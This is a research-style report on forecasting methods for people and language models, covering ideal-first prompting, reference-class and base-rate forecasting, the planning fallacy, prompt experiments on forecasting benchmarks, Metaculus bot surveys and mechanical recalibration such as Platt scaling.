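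In Study 3, people who gave a distribution or an interval before making their prediction were 0.76 points less accurate than people who predicted first. Part of that difference came from chance, because one of the groups that predicted first had a lower error than the control group even before their tasks differed. Still, the result does not support the small gain from bounds that Mandel and colleagues found in their experiments.

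### What a test on language models would need

All these experiments tested people, and there are reasons to doubt that ideal-first prompting would work the same way on a language model. Tanner and Carlson's explanation is about people predicting their own behavior, whereas a model forecasting UK growth has no stake in the result. Plans and announcements in its training data may have made its forecasts optimistic, but a researcher would have to establish that first. The ideal estimate would also stay in the conversation, where it could act as an anchor. Asking a model for more numbers doesn't reliably help either, as Jhang found with five weighted estimates.

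A researcher could start without any outcomes by asking a model for the ordinary, best-case and worst-case values of the same quantity, each in a new conversation, and calculating where the ordinary forecast falls on a scale from 0 (the worst case) to 1 (the best case). If it is usually close to 1, the model may be assuming ideal conditions. If it is around 0.5, Tanner and Carlson's explanation doesn't apply, and any benefit from the prompt must have another source. Full distributions could add detail. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) sets out a plan to compare people and models this way, treating a narrower distribution as a sign of greater certainty. Hu and Simmons's results suggest caution with that measure, since the format can widen a distribution.

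The main experiment would use several hundred unresolved questions about quantities such as growth rates and completion dates. Some would have a desirable direction and others would not. After a first forecast, the model would receive one of these requests in a separate copy of the conversation:

- give the best case, then forecast again
- give the worst case, then forecast again
- answer an unrelated question of similar length, then forecast again

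The researcher would also need a fresh forecast for each question and a version of the first forecasts corrected for average optimism.

If the best-case prompt works by contrast, it should make forecasts more cautious on questions where one outcome is desirable and not change them on neutral questions. A drop of the same size on every question would suggest that the model habitually gives a lower second number. The revision would count as informed only if the new forecasts were also more accurate than the corrected first forecasts because they moved furthest on the questions where the model had overlooked a real obstacle.

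## Starting from a reference class

A forecaster can also set the case aside first and ask how similar cases turned out. In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw how much this can change an answer while he was helping to write a school curriculum on decision-making in Israel. He asked everyone on the team, including its expert on curriculum design, to estimate how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team finished eight years later.

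Kahneman and Dan Lovallo told this story in 1993 to illustrate the difference between the inside view and the outside view. Someone who takes the inside view thinks about the case itself, including the plan, the likely obstacles and how events might unfold, while someone who takes the outside view treats the case as one of a group and predicts from how the group fared. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had drawn much the same distinction in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) explains it as the difference between singular information, which concerns the task at hand, and distributional information, which concerns how long similar tasks took.

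The expert already knew about the other teams, and the second question only made him use that knowledge. But a forecaster can also look up past cases that played no part in the first answer. This makes the method different in kind from the other contrastive prompts, such as a premortem or a list of counterarguments, which rework what the forecaster already knows. Tao and colleagues argue that rereading an answer brings in no outside information, but counting past quarters of UK growth can add facts, so their argument doesn't apply to it.

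### From past cases to a forecast

The method has three steps: choose a reference class, find how often the event happened in it, and adjust that frequency for what is different about the present case. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the first quarter's 0.6%. Suppose, using made-up counts, that the first estimate exceeded the previous quarter's figure in 18 of the last 40 quarters, a base rate of 45%.

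For the adjustment, suppose that the monthly figures for April were strong, and that figures this strong are three times as common in quarters that beat the previous one as in quarters that don't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

new odds = p/(1 − p) × likelihood ratio

The base rate of 45% has odds of 0.82. Multiplying by 3 gives 2.45, which is a probability of 71%.

On a second pass, the forecaster can run the same formula backward to test the first answer. The odds are 0.82 at 45% and 4 at 80%, so moving from 45% to 80% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4/0.82, or about 4.9. The forecaster can then ask whether the evidence is that strong. This question is narrower than "Are you sure?" and can also show that the first forecast was too cautious.

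For rare events, the frequency has to fit the time that is left. If an event happened k times in n years and t years remain, and it is equally likely at any time, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − exp(−kt/n)

Three occurrences in 20 years, for example, imply a 14% chance in the next year.

For quantities, Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction that moves an intuitive estimate toward the average of the class:

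corrected estimate = class average + r × (first estimate − class average)

Here r measures how closely such estimates have tracked results in the past, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If someone expects a new kitchen to take 5 weeks, similar kitchens took 10 on average and r is 0.4, the corrected estimate starts at 10 weeks and moves 40% of the way towards 5, which gives 8 weeks.

### Which cases count as similar

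A different reference class can give a very different answer. First-quarter growth of 0.6% was fairly strong, and growth often falls back after a strong quarter. A forecaster could therefore count only the quarters that followed growth of 0.5% or more. Suppose there were ten of these, and growth rose further in two.

| Reference class | Growth beat the previous quarter | Base rate | After the April figures |
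|---|---|---|---|
| All recent quarters | 18 of 40 | 45% | 71% |
| Quarters after growth of 0.5% or more | 2 of 10 | 20% | 43% |

Both rows use the same evidence from April and the same arithmetic, yet the forecasts are 28 points apart, on opposite sides of 50%. Starting from 20%, a forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 to justify the original 80%.

The narrower class is more like the present case, but it has fewer members. With ten quarters, the standard error of the base rate is about 13 points, compared with 8 points for the full 40. One compromise is to treat the broad rate as if it were worth some number of extra cases, m, and add these to the narrow class:

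base rate = (k + m × broad rate)/(n + m)

With k = 2, n = 10 and m = 10, this gives (2 + 4.5)/20, or 32.5%, and the April figures raise it to 59%. Choosing m means judging how much the narrow class differs from the broad one.

Narrowing the class also changes which adjustments are legitimate. If a forecaster has counted only quarters after strong growth, the 20% already includes growth's tendency to fall back, so they shouldn't lower the forecast again for that reason.

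There is no formula for choosing the right reference class. Kahneman and Tversky noted that past cases can seem so different that people can't compare them meaningfully. A second pass adds another risk, because a forecaster who can see that the first answer was 80% might look for a class that supports it. With a language model, choosing the class in a new conversation that doesn't include the first forecast would remove this risk.

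Using several reference classes makes the forecast depend less on any one choice of class. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt that tells a model to identify different reference classes before considering the details of the question, estimate a probability for each, and weight them by how informative they are about the case. With any wording, the frequencies still have to come from the model's training or from a search. The next section gives the scores of their base-rate prompts.

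### Past experience that people leave unused

People often remember a relevant base rate and ignore it. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their previous projects later than expected. When the researchers asked other students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment, 74% of their thoughts were about how the work would go and only 7% were about past experience. Kahneman and Tversky called it the planning fallacy when people know that similar projects ran late but expect their own to go to plan.

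In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether reminding students of when they had finished past assignments would improve their predictions. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first reported how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the researchers told them to keep this in mind. A third group reported the same thing, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual pattern, and used their own experience to describe a plausible way this could happen.

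| Average | Control | Recalled the past | Connected the past to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Error, ignoring direction | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Recalling the past had almost no effect on its own. Connecting it to the task removed the optimism, and twice as many students finished by the time they had predicted as in the control group. But the predictions were no more accurate, because as many students now overestimated how long they would take as underestimated it. Errors of two days in opposite directions average to zero, but each prediction is still two days off. The instruction therefore corrected a bias without producing what this report calls an informed revision.

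The same researchers found a similar result in a study of honors theses. Students expected to finish in 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. When they assumed that everything would go as poorly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days. These predictions were less biased, but the typical error was still about 23 days.

The students' past was also a poor guide to this assignment. They reported usually finishing 1.3 days before a deadline. The average deadline was about 10.5 days away, so applying their base rate literally would have predicted a finish in about 9.2 days. That is roughly 2.5 days too long, a larger average error than the control group made by being optimistic. The students seem to have treated the base rate as a reason for caution rather than as a starting number, since their predictions did not correlate significantly with their usual finishing times.

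Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that the third group may have improved because they imagined a slower course of events, rather than because they recalled the past. Later experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues make this less likely, because students in them ignored the pessimistic stories they had written about their assignments. Still, no group in the 1994 study wrote a story without drawing on the past, so the study can't separate the effects of the two parts of the instruction. The students answered the questions before making any prediction, so this was a single-pass instruction.

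Observers were more willing than the students to use past performance. In a fifth study, each student from the control group had three observers, who predicted when that student would finish. When the observers saw the student's usual finishing times, about 70% mentioned past performance in explaining their predictions. But observers expected the work to take 8.5 days on average, and it took 6.8, so they were too pessimistic by about as much as the students had been too optimistic. The accuracy of an outside view depends on how well the reference class matches the case.

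### Adding a margin to the cost of a project

Large construction projects offer better reference classes than students' memories, because the estimates and final costs are often on record. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the two for 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost about 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more.

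Flyvbjerg turned such records into a method called reference class forecasting. Planners rank the past overruns in a class, decide what chance they want of staying within budget, and find the overrun that the same share of past projects did not exceed. They then add that percentage to their own estimate. In 2004 guidance for the UK's Department for Transport, the addition for rail was 40% for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance.

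One of the first uses was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners had a basic estimate of £255 million and had added a reserve that brought it to about £320 million. With the rail figures, the budget became

£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million for a 50% chance

£255 million × 1.57 = £400 million for an 80% chance

Based on the outcomes of other rail projects, the planners' own reserve was therefore too small to give them even a 50% chance of staying within budget. The city later changed the scheme, and the shortened line that opened in 2014 cost more than £770 million. The two figures are for different projects, so comparing them can't show how accurate the forecast was, but it does illustrate that costs in the worst fifth of cases can be far above the 80% mark.

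This kind of forecast can be tested. If the rail figure is right, about one rail project in five should still exceed its enlarged budget, and a much higher or lower share would mean the margin was wrong. The margin is based on real overruns, while most research on premortems has no data on real outcomes. But because the margin came from those past projects, a full test needs later ones, and a bigger budget might itself encourage people to spend more.

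The method applies the same percentage to every rail project and a different one to road projects, so it can improve accuracy more than a single correction for all projects would. It also works whatever caused the low estimates. Buehler and colleagues point out that backers of public projects may deliberately underestimate costs to win approval. Asking backers who do this to reflect on their estimates would achieve little, but the correction is based on past overruns and doesn't depend on their honesty.

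### Training for forecasting tournaments

Base rates were also part of a training course that Welton Chang and colleagues evaluated in 2016. The course took less than an hour, and they randomly assigned some volunteers to it over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained forecasters did. For a forecaster who would otherwise score 0.20, that is an improvement of 0.012 to 0.022, at least as large as most of the prompt effects in Schoenegger and colleagues' first experiment.

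The first item in the course was to look for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. The course also taught people to search for the right information, update their forecasts, use statistical models, review past mistakes and spend their effort where it would help most. Everyone in the trained groups received all of this training, so the 6% to 11% gain is for the course as a whole, and the researchers called for further work to separate the effects of its parts.

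There is some evidence that base rates contributed to accuracy. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the forecaster reported using a comparison class. However, forecasters chose when to use one, and they may have done so mostly on questions where past cases were easy to find. Those questions may also have been easier to forecast.

Base rates could also help by reducing noise, which Satopää and colleagues found was the main benefit of such training for people working alone. Two forecasters who start from 45% and adjust modestly will disagree less than two who each start from the first story that comes to mind.

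### Base rates from a model's memory

A language model without a search tool has to take its base rate from memory. It may recall the right figure for a common statistic, such as how often sitting US presidents win re-election. It probably has no count to recall of how often the first estimate of UK growth has beaten the previous quarter's, but it can still write "about 45%" as fluently as if it had looked it up. An invented base rate adds no data and may do harm, because it stays in the text and the final forecast can anchor on it.

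In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested a procedure of this kind on PaLM 2, a now-obsolete Google model. The events came from a prediction market among Google employees, where 78 were open on the date the researchers chose. The model first wrote a question about the frequency of similar events, such as how many members of the House of Representatives had stepped down early in the past 100 years. It answered the question from memory, then made its forecast with that answer in its context.

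| Prompt | Brier score | Events that happened | Events that did not | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a probability | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| "Superforecaster" instructions | 0.148 | 0.333 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| The same instructions plus a base rate | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows. Adding the base rate made the score slightly worse overall, much worse for events that happened and better for those that didn't. Lower probabilities for all events would produce this pattern, so the model's base rates may have been too low. With the two groups weighted equally, its forecasts did slightly worse than a constant 50%, which scores 0.25.

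This is weak evidence against base rates in general. The scores imply that only about 20 of the 78 events happened, and a difference of 0.008 on so few questions could easily be luck. The "superforecaster" instructions already included considering comparison classes and base rates, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding a separate step for stating a base rate. Pratt and colleagues also did not check whether the base rates were correct, so we can't tell whether the model had wrong figures or misused correct ones, which would call for different remedies.

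A real base rate is at least a useful benchmark for models. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) compares model forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Of those trials, 75.4% were. Forecasting from the base rate alone scored 0.193, where lower is better. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini did better, at 0.101 to 0.130, though some of their lead may come from remembering the outcomes. DeepSeek did worse, at 0.223, because it gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Mechanical recalibration lowered its score to 0.148.

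All four models underestimated completion on average. Claude's mean forecast was 65.8%, almost ten points too low. Raising each of its forecasts by that gap would lower its Brier score by the gap squared, about 0.009. Knowing the base rate could therefore help even a model that already distinguishes well between trials, but most of its accuracy has to come from the details of each trial.

### Outside-view steps in forecasting agents

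Forecasting agents can search for a base rate instead of recalling one, and many of their developers now build the outside view into the instructions. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays past events from the prediction market Polymarket, giving agents only the news available on each date. Its instructions include a step headed "Set the outside view first", in which the agent has to find the base rate for the relevant reference class and anchor its first estimate there. Later the agent weighs the evidence about the case, asks what would have to be true for the forecast to be wrong, and moves away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies. The instructions also warn against putting invented numbers into a formula.

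The instruction to start from a base rate appears whether or not the agent can search. Without tools, the 12 models had an average Brier score of 0.762, barely better than the 0.771 for giving every outcome an equal chance. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.) With search, full articles and the ability to run code, the average fell to 0.625, and every model improved. So the instruction did little to help models that had only their memory to work with. The improvement with tools can't be credited to base rates in particular, because the tools supplied all kinds of evidence, including recent news about the event.

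Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, use the same outside-view step in an agent that they trained on the outcomes of past events. Training lowered GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score on the Forecast-Dojo questions from 0.731 to 0.626. In further experiments, they changed the number of training dates, how training rewarded good forecasts, and which articles the model could read. They kept the outside-view step throughout, as did the Forecast-Dojo team, so neither set of results shows what the step contributes.

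*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, AuditForecast, which makes the starting point more explicit. The agent first calculates a base probability, usually from a quantitative model if one suits the question. For a stock price, the model might be a formula based on how much the price normally moves. The agent then looks for facts that the calculation leaves out, gives each a likelihood ratio, and multiplies the odds by these ratios, as in the UK growth example. It has to check that no fact is already part of the base probability and that no two facts reflect the same cause.

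With GPT-5.4, this procedure scored 0.1225 on Polymarket questions, compared with 0.1342 for an ordinary agent that searched and then chose a number. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980 and the adjusted forecast scored 0.0938, so most of the accuracy on these questions came from the base probability. However, this comparison removes the adjustments and keeps the base probability, while a test of the outside view should do the reverse. Many of the base probabilities also come from a formula for price movements rather than a count of similar events.

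The agent's records show both weaknesses we would expect from the UK growth example. For questions about stock price ranges, the agent used the same type of formula 91.8% of the time, but it took its measure of how much the price moves from different sources, much as two forecasters might count different sets of quarters. Another model reviewed the adjustments after the event and judged 73% to be in the right direction, but it found that the agent overstated the importance of a fact much more often than it understated it, so a forecaster can find a good base rate and still move too far from it.

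*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) comes closest to testing the base rate itself. For questions about data series, such as whether a stock will be above its current price on a later date, Murphy gave the agent the base rate for that type of question. This had a negligible effect on the agent's accuracy, which Murphy attributes to the better data the agent found by searching. The same base rates helped a simple baseline that used no language model. On these questions, the reported results correspond to Brier scores of about 0.17 for the baseline and 0.14 for the agent.

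Murphy's result concerns a number supplied from outside, but an agent that doesn't receive one can still look for its own. To measure the effect of the outside-view step, a researcher would have to rerun the same agent on the same questions with that step deleted from its instructions. Forecast-Dojo would make this fairly easy, because it can replay each event with the same news. A test of the second pass would need one more change, since all these agents look for a base rate before they commit to a forecast. The agent would have to answer first, then receive either a request for a base rate or a neutral request to continue its research. Both cases would need the same search tools and budget, because otherwise a gain from more searching could be mistaken for a gain from the outside view.

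## Prompt comparisons on questions with known outcomes

Some experiments isolate the effect of a piece of advice by testing different prompts on the same models and questions. Schoenegger and colleagues did this with 38 prompts, one of them a plain request for a probability.

### Thirty-seven pieces of advice

The researchers took 100 yes-or-no questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, all resolving in December 2024, and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ended in July 2024 or earlier. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year. Another was whether a weather station in Clermont-Ferrand would be warmer on December 15 than on December 8. The prompts contained no news, so they could only help the models use information from their training data, which includes very little that helps predict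 next week's weather.

The control prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100% and specified the format. The other 37 prompts each added or changed an instruction. Each model answered each question once per prompt, with randomness turned off. The researchers wanted 15,200 forecasts, but 419 were missing, many because one prompt allowed the models to abstain.

A negative difference from the control's Brier score means the advice helped. The researchers preregistered two analyses. The main one is a mixed model, a regression that estimates an effect for each prompt while allowing for differences between questions and between models. The simpler one is a t-test for each prompt, which checks whether the prompt's average difference is zero and treats every forecast as independent. With 37 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance alone, so both analyses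 correct for multiple tests.

| Prompt | Main analysis: change in Brier score | Corrected p-value | Simple analysis: change in Brier score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 | 0.13 | −0.019 | 0.02 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 0.25 | −0.016 | 0.04 |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 0.39 | −0.014 | 0.09 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 0.40 | −0.013 | 0.09 |
| Metacognition | −0.005 | 0.57 | −0.010 | 0.15 |
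| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | 0.57 | −0.009 | 0.23 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | 0.64 | −0.009 | 0.35 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | 0.67 | −0.008 | 0.43 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | below 0.001 | +0.025 | 0.04 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | +0.033 | below 0.001 | +0.028 | 0.01 |

In the main analysis, only the Bayesian and propose-evaluate-select prompts differed significantly from the control, and both made forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt instructed models to start from a prior probability and update it after each new piece of information. The propose-evaluate-select prompt instructed them to give five candidate answers, assess each, and choose the most promising. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated Bayesian updating without being able to do it, and that proposing and judging several forecasts in one reply confused them. Choosing one candidate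 also loses the benefit of averaging all five.

In the simple analysis, three prompts are significantly better than the control. Two are about base rates. One asks how often similar events have happened, and the other in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. The third, called step-back, tells the model to name a general principle before it answers.

### Why the two analyses disagree about base rates

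The researchers write that the effects are weaker in the main analysis, which accounts for variation between questions and models. For the base-rate prompt, the estimate shrinks from 0.016 to 0.011. The standard error is about 0.005 in both analyses, so the weaker effect comes from the smaller estimate rather than from lower precision.

In every row of the table, the estimates from the simple and main analyses differ by the same 0.005. Across all 37 prompts, the simple analysis's estimates average −0.005, and the main analysis's average almost exactly zero. We would expect this if the main analysis had compared each prompt with the average of the 37, although the paper describes a comparison with the control.

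If so, the two analyses measure different things. The base-rate prompt beat a bare request by 0.016 but beat the typical prompt with some extra instruction by only 0.011, and among 37 prompts a lead that size could easily be luck. The comparison with the typical prompt is arguably more useful here, because it works somewhat like a control with neutral wording. In the simple analysis, a prompt that only had the model repeat the question before answering improved the score by 0.011, and the premortem improved it by 0.013. Most of the premortem's gain may therefore have come from having the model write something before it gave a number.

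The published p-values for the main analysis also seem to have been corrected twice. The frequency prompt has a z-score of −2.56, which normally corresponds to a p-value of 0.010. Correcting once for 37 tests gives 0.128, which the paper lists as uncorrected, and correcting again gives its final figure of 0.774. The table above uses the values after one correction. The same two prompts are significant with one correction or two.

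The simple analysis errs in the other direction by treating the four models' forecasts on a question as independent. If ρ is the correlation between their differences from the control, the standard error should be larger by a factor of

√(1 + 3ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 1.38. The t-statistic for the base-rate prompt would then fall from 2.97 to about 2.2, which would not be significant after the correction. So the evidence that base rates helped these models is suggestive at best. The evidence for the frequency prompt, which did best in both analyses, is a little stronger.

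### Bolder forecasts and better forecasts

A prompt can change the Brier score by making forecasts bolder or more cautious, and the published averages allow a rough check of how much this mattered. For any forecast p and outcome o,

(p − o)² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)² − 2(p − 0.5)(o − 0.5)

The second term is the cost of moving away from 50%, and the third is the reward for moving in the right direction. Let v be the average of the second term and B the Brier score. If a single rule stretched or shrank all the forecasts around 50% by the best possible amount, the score would become

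0.25 − (0.25 + v − B)²/(4v)

The reported means and standard deviations give v for each prompt. The models' overall scores imply a control score of about 0.221, and the simple analysis gives the differences from that score.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Implied Brier score | After the best stretching or shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 points | 0.221 | 0.220 |
| Frequency-based reasoning | 15.2 points | 0.202 | 0.202 |
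| Base rate first | 15.9 points | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Premortem | 15.4 points | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Self-critique | 16.5 points | 0.212 | 0.210 |
| Propose-evaluate-select | 17.5 points | 0.249 | 0.237 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | 0.246 | 0.232 |

The two harmful prompts produced the boldest forecasts in the study, and about half of the damage came from overconfidence. Shrinking the forecasts would have repaired that half but not the rest, so they were probably also worse at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

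Stretching or shrinking the control forecasts would hardly have improved them, so it can't explain the gain from base rates. A general shift downward might explain some of it. The average forecast was 45.3% with the control prompt and 42.8% with the base-rate prompt. If 35% of the events happened, lowering every control forecast by 2.5 points would have improved the score by 0.0045, more than a quarter of the base-rate prompt's 0.016 improvement. These figures are approximate because some forecasts are missing and each difference from the control has a standard error of about 0.005 or more.

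### Combining the prompts

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the most promising advice from the first study. Others came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt generators or from earlier research on forecasting.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simple analysis |
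|---|---|---|
| All advice drawn from research on people | −0.009 | −0.017 |
| Base rate first + frequency-based reasoning | −0.004 | −0.012 |
| Base rate first + step-by-step reasoning | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| Scenarios + premortem | +0.004 | −0.004 |
| Conditional odds | +0.023 | +0.016 |

None of the gains was significant in the main analysis, and none survived the correction in the simple one. The gains weren't additive either. In the first study, the base-rate prompt and the step-by-step prompt each improved the simple score by 0.016, but together they improved it by only 0.007. The researchers had also chosen the component prompts based on their results on these same questions. Any luck that raised a prompt's score the first time should have raised it again, so the weak results are more convincing.

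The conditional-odds prompt made forecasts significantly worse in the main analysis, even though experienced human forecasters had written it. It has the model give odds for the event, invent two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each statement is true, and then settle on a final figure. The prompt doesn't have the model estimate how likely the related statements are, so the model has no sound way to weigh the new odds against the first. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while each model's average over all prompts was between 41.5% and 44.8%.

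Both studies tested single-pass instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about second passes. All six models are obsolete. Current models reason at length before they reply, and they may already do much of what the better prompts were designed to elicit. The results for o1 and o1-mini were much like those for the other models, which is some evidence that the findings extend to reasoning models, but both were very early ones.

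### Automated searches for a better prompt

People wrote most of these prompts by hand, and a computer can try many more. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, built a program that improves prompts by a process like evolution. It starts from the prompt that Metaculus gives its own forecasting bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web research, generates 25 alternatives, and the program scores each one on 112 questions. Gemini then alters and combines the five best to produce 25 more, and the process repeats until the program has tested 100. The best prompts are then tested on a separate set of 230 questions.

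The starting prompt already included instructions to describe one scenario leading to No and one leading to Yes, and to give extra weight to the status quo. The best prompts the search found for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on red and blue teaming, in which one side attacks a forecast and the other defends it. The search therefore mostly compared elaborate contrastive instructions with a simple contrastive instruction.

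Wilson didn't wait for the questions to resolve. Instead, the program treated the Metaculus community's forecast, c, as the true probability and gave a forecast of p the score

100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

Always answering 50% scores zero. Copying the community's forecast scored 38.8 on the test questions, the highest possible score. The drawback is that a forecaster who knows better than the community scores lower than one who copies it. If the community says 70% and the true probability is 80%, a bot that answers 80% scores 7.8 and one that answers 70% scores 11.9.

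| Model | Starting prompt | Best prompt from the search | Second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

The columns list the prompts in order of their training scores. The weakest model improved most, while the model trained to reason got slightly worse. The prompts that worked for GPT-4.1 also helped two other OpenAI models but lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so a prompt that helps one model may hurt another.

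In the live Fall 2025 tournament, the GPT-4.1 prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, while the same model with the starting prompt averaged 4.71, according to Metaculus (2026), a summary of 11 of the platform's analyses. Each bot forecast about 350 questions. Memorizing the training questions can't fully explain the lower score, because the prompt had won on test questions that the search never used. Metaculus suggests several other explanations, including that the community forecasts were out of date and that agreeing with the community differs from being right. In development, each prompt produced one forecast per question, while Metaculus's live bots normally combine five. Combining forecasts may remove some of the random error that a better prompt would have removed.

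Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* shows that GPT-4.1 with the optimized prompt came seventh among the 65 bots that Metaculus runs itself in the Spring 2026 tournament, narrowly ahead of the standard version of GPT-5.2. But to know whether the prompt helped, we would need to compare GPT-4.1 with and without it.

One result from the searches does match the experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues. In both rounds of prompt optimization, prompts with "Bayesian" in their title did worse than average or worse than the control. Wilson noticed this before the Schoenegger paper appeared but warns against giving it much weight. Bayesian arithmetic doesn't necessarily make forecasts worse, since AuditForecast, which uses it with a newer model and a search tool, did better than an ordinary agent.

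### What the makers of bots report

Metaculus also surveys tournament entrants about how their bots work. In the Fall 2025 survey, which had 39 respondents, prize winners who said they calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher than other winners (correlation 0.38, p = 0.03). About six of the top 15 bots (40%) did so, compared with about one bot (7%) in the lower half of the winners.

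There is even less evidence on critique steps. Winners' bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for other bots, but they usually divided those calls among research, forecasting, critique and combining forecasts, so the comparison can't show which use helped. One winner said the model in the final stage was bad at being truly critical.

All of this is correlation. Someone careful enough to calculate base rates may also check their code for bugs, pay for better models and read more sources. The next survey, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, covers Spring 2026 and gives correlations for specific practices across about 41 bots:

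| Practice | Correlation with score, Spring 2026 | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates base rates | +0.02 | 0.91 |
| Criticizes its own forecasts | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Considers scenarios | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Combines several forecasts | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| Pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100% | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Checks similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.03 |

None of the 33 features in the survey was significant after correction. The link with base rates no longer appears, but with so few bots, a true correlation of 0.3 could produce an estimate near zero. The Fall figure was just as uncertain and came from comparing winners only with one another. Both surveys are compatible with a modest benefit or none. Combining forecasts had a negative correlation even though averaging usually helps for mathematical reasons, so these figures show little about cause.

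### What mechanical recalibration achieves

Platt scaling, the mechanical recalibration described earlier, is a useful benchmark for these prompts. Metaculus reports in its 2026 summary that Platt scaling improved the Brier score of tournament bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. That matches the simple estimate for the base-rate prompt and exceeds the estimates for the premortem, pros and cons, and self-critique. However, the question sets and models differ, and Metaculus's bots could read recent news. Platt scaling also would not have done much for the control forecasts in the Schoenegger study, which were already cautious, because it helps more when a model is too bold.

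*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared several such adjustments on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. It also measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't, using the AUC. This is the probability that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it can't raise the AUC.

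| Method | Claude Sonnet 4: Brier score | AUC | Qwen3-32B: Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.158 | 0.661 |
| Average of several forecasts | 0.143 | 0.736 | 0.143 | 0.700 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.142 | 0.661 |
| Trained calibrator | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.133 | 0.686 |

Platt scaling gained 0.017 for Claude Sonnet 4 without improving discrimination. Averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B gained nearly as much and also improved the AUC. (The average for Claude Sonnet 4 used only three forecasts.) These two simple methods are strong alternatives to any second-pass prompt, and a developer could use both.

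The trained calibrator in the last row is a small language model that takes the question and the first forecast and produces a new forecast. It was trained on outcomes and human forecasts. Because it uses the question, it can adjust two forecasts of 80% differently, which a single rule for all questions cannot do. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues also gave it the first model's written reasoning. The Brier score moved from 0.126 to 0.125 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.136 to 0.137 for Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning apparently added little useful information to the question and the first forecast, at least for a calibrator this small.

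Mechanical rules can also fail when the questions change. On questions from another market, Kalshi, Platt scaling worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251. A rule that corrects overconfidence on one platform may overcorrect on another. A good second-pass prompt might avoid this if it led the model to adjust its forecast for each question, but Dai and colleagues didn't test one.

### Risk judgments with recorded outcomes

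No one appears to have published a test that scores a model's risk judgments before and after one of these second-pass prompts against recorded outcomes, such as patients' complications or project overruns. The Metaculus summary draws on about 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks, but identifies none that tested bots on an organization's internal questions, such as whether a project would finish on time, using internal documents.

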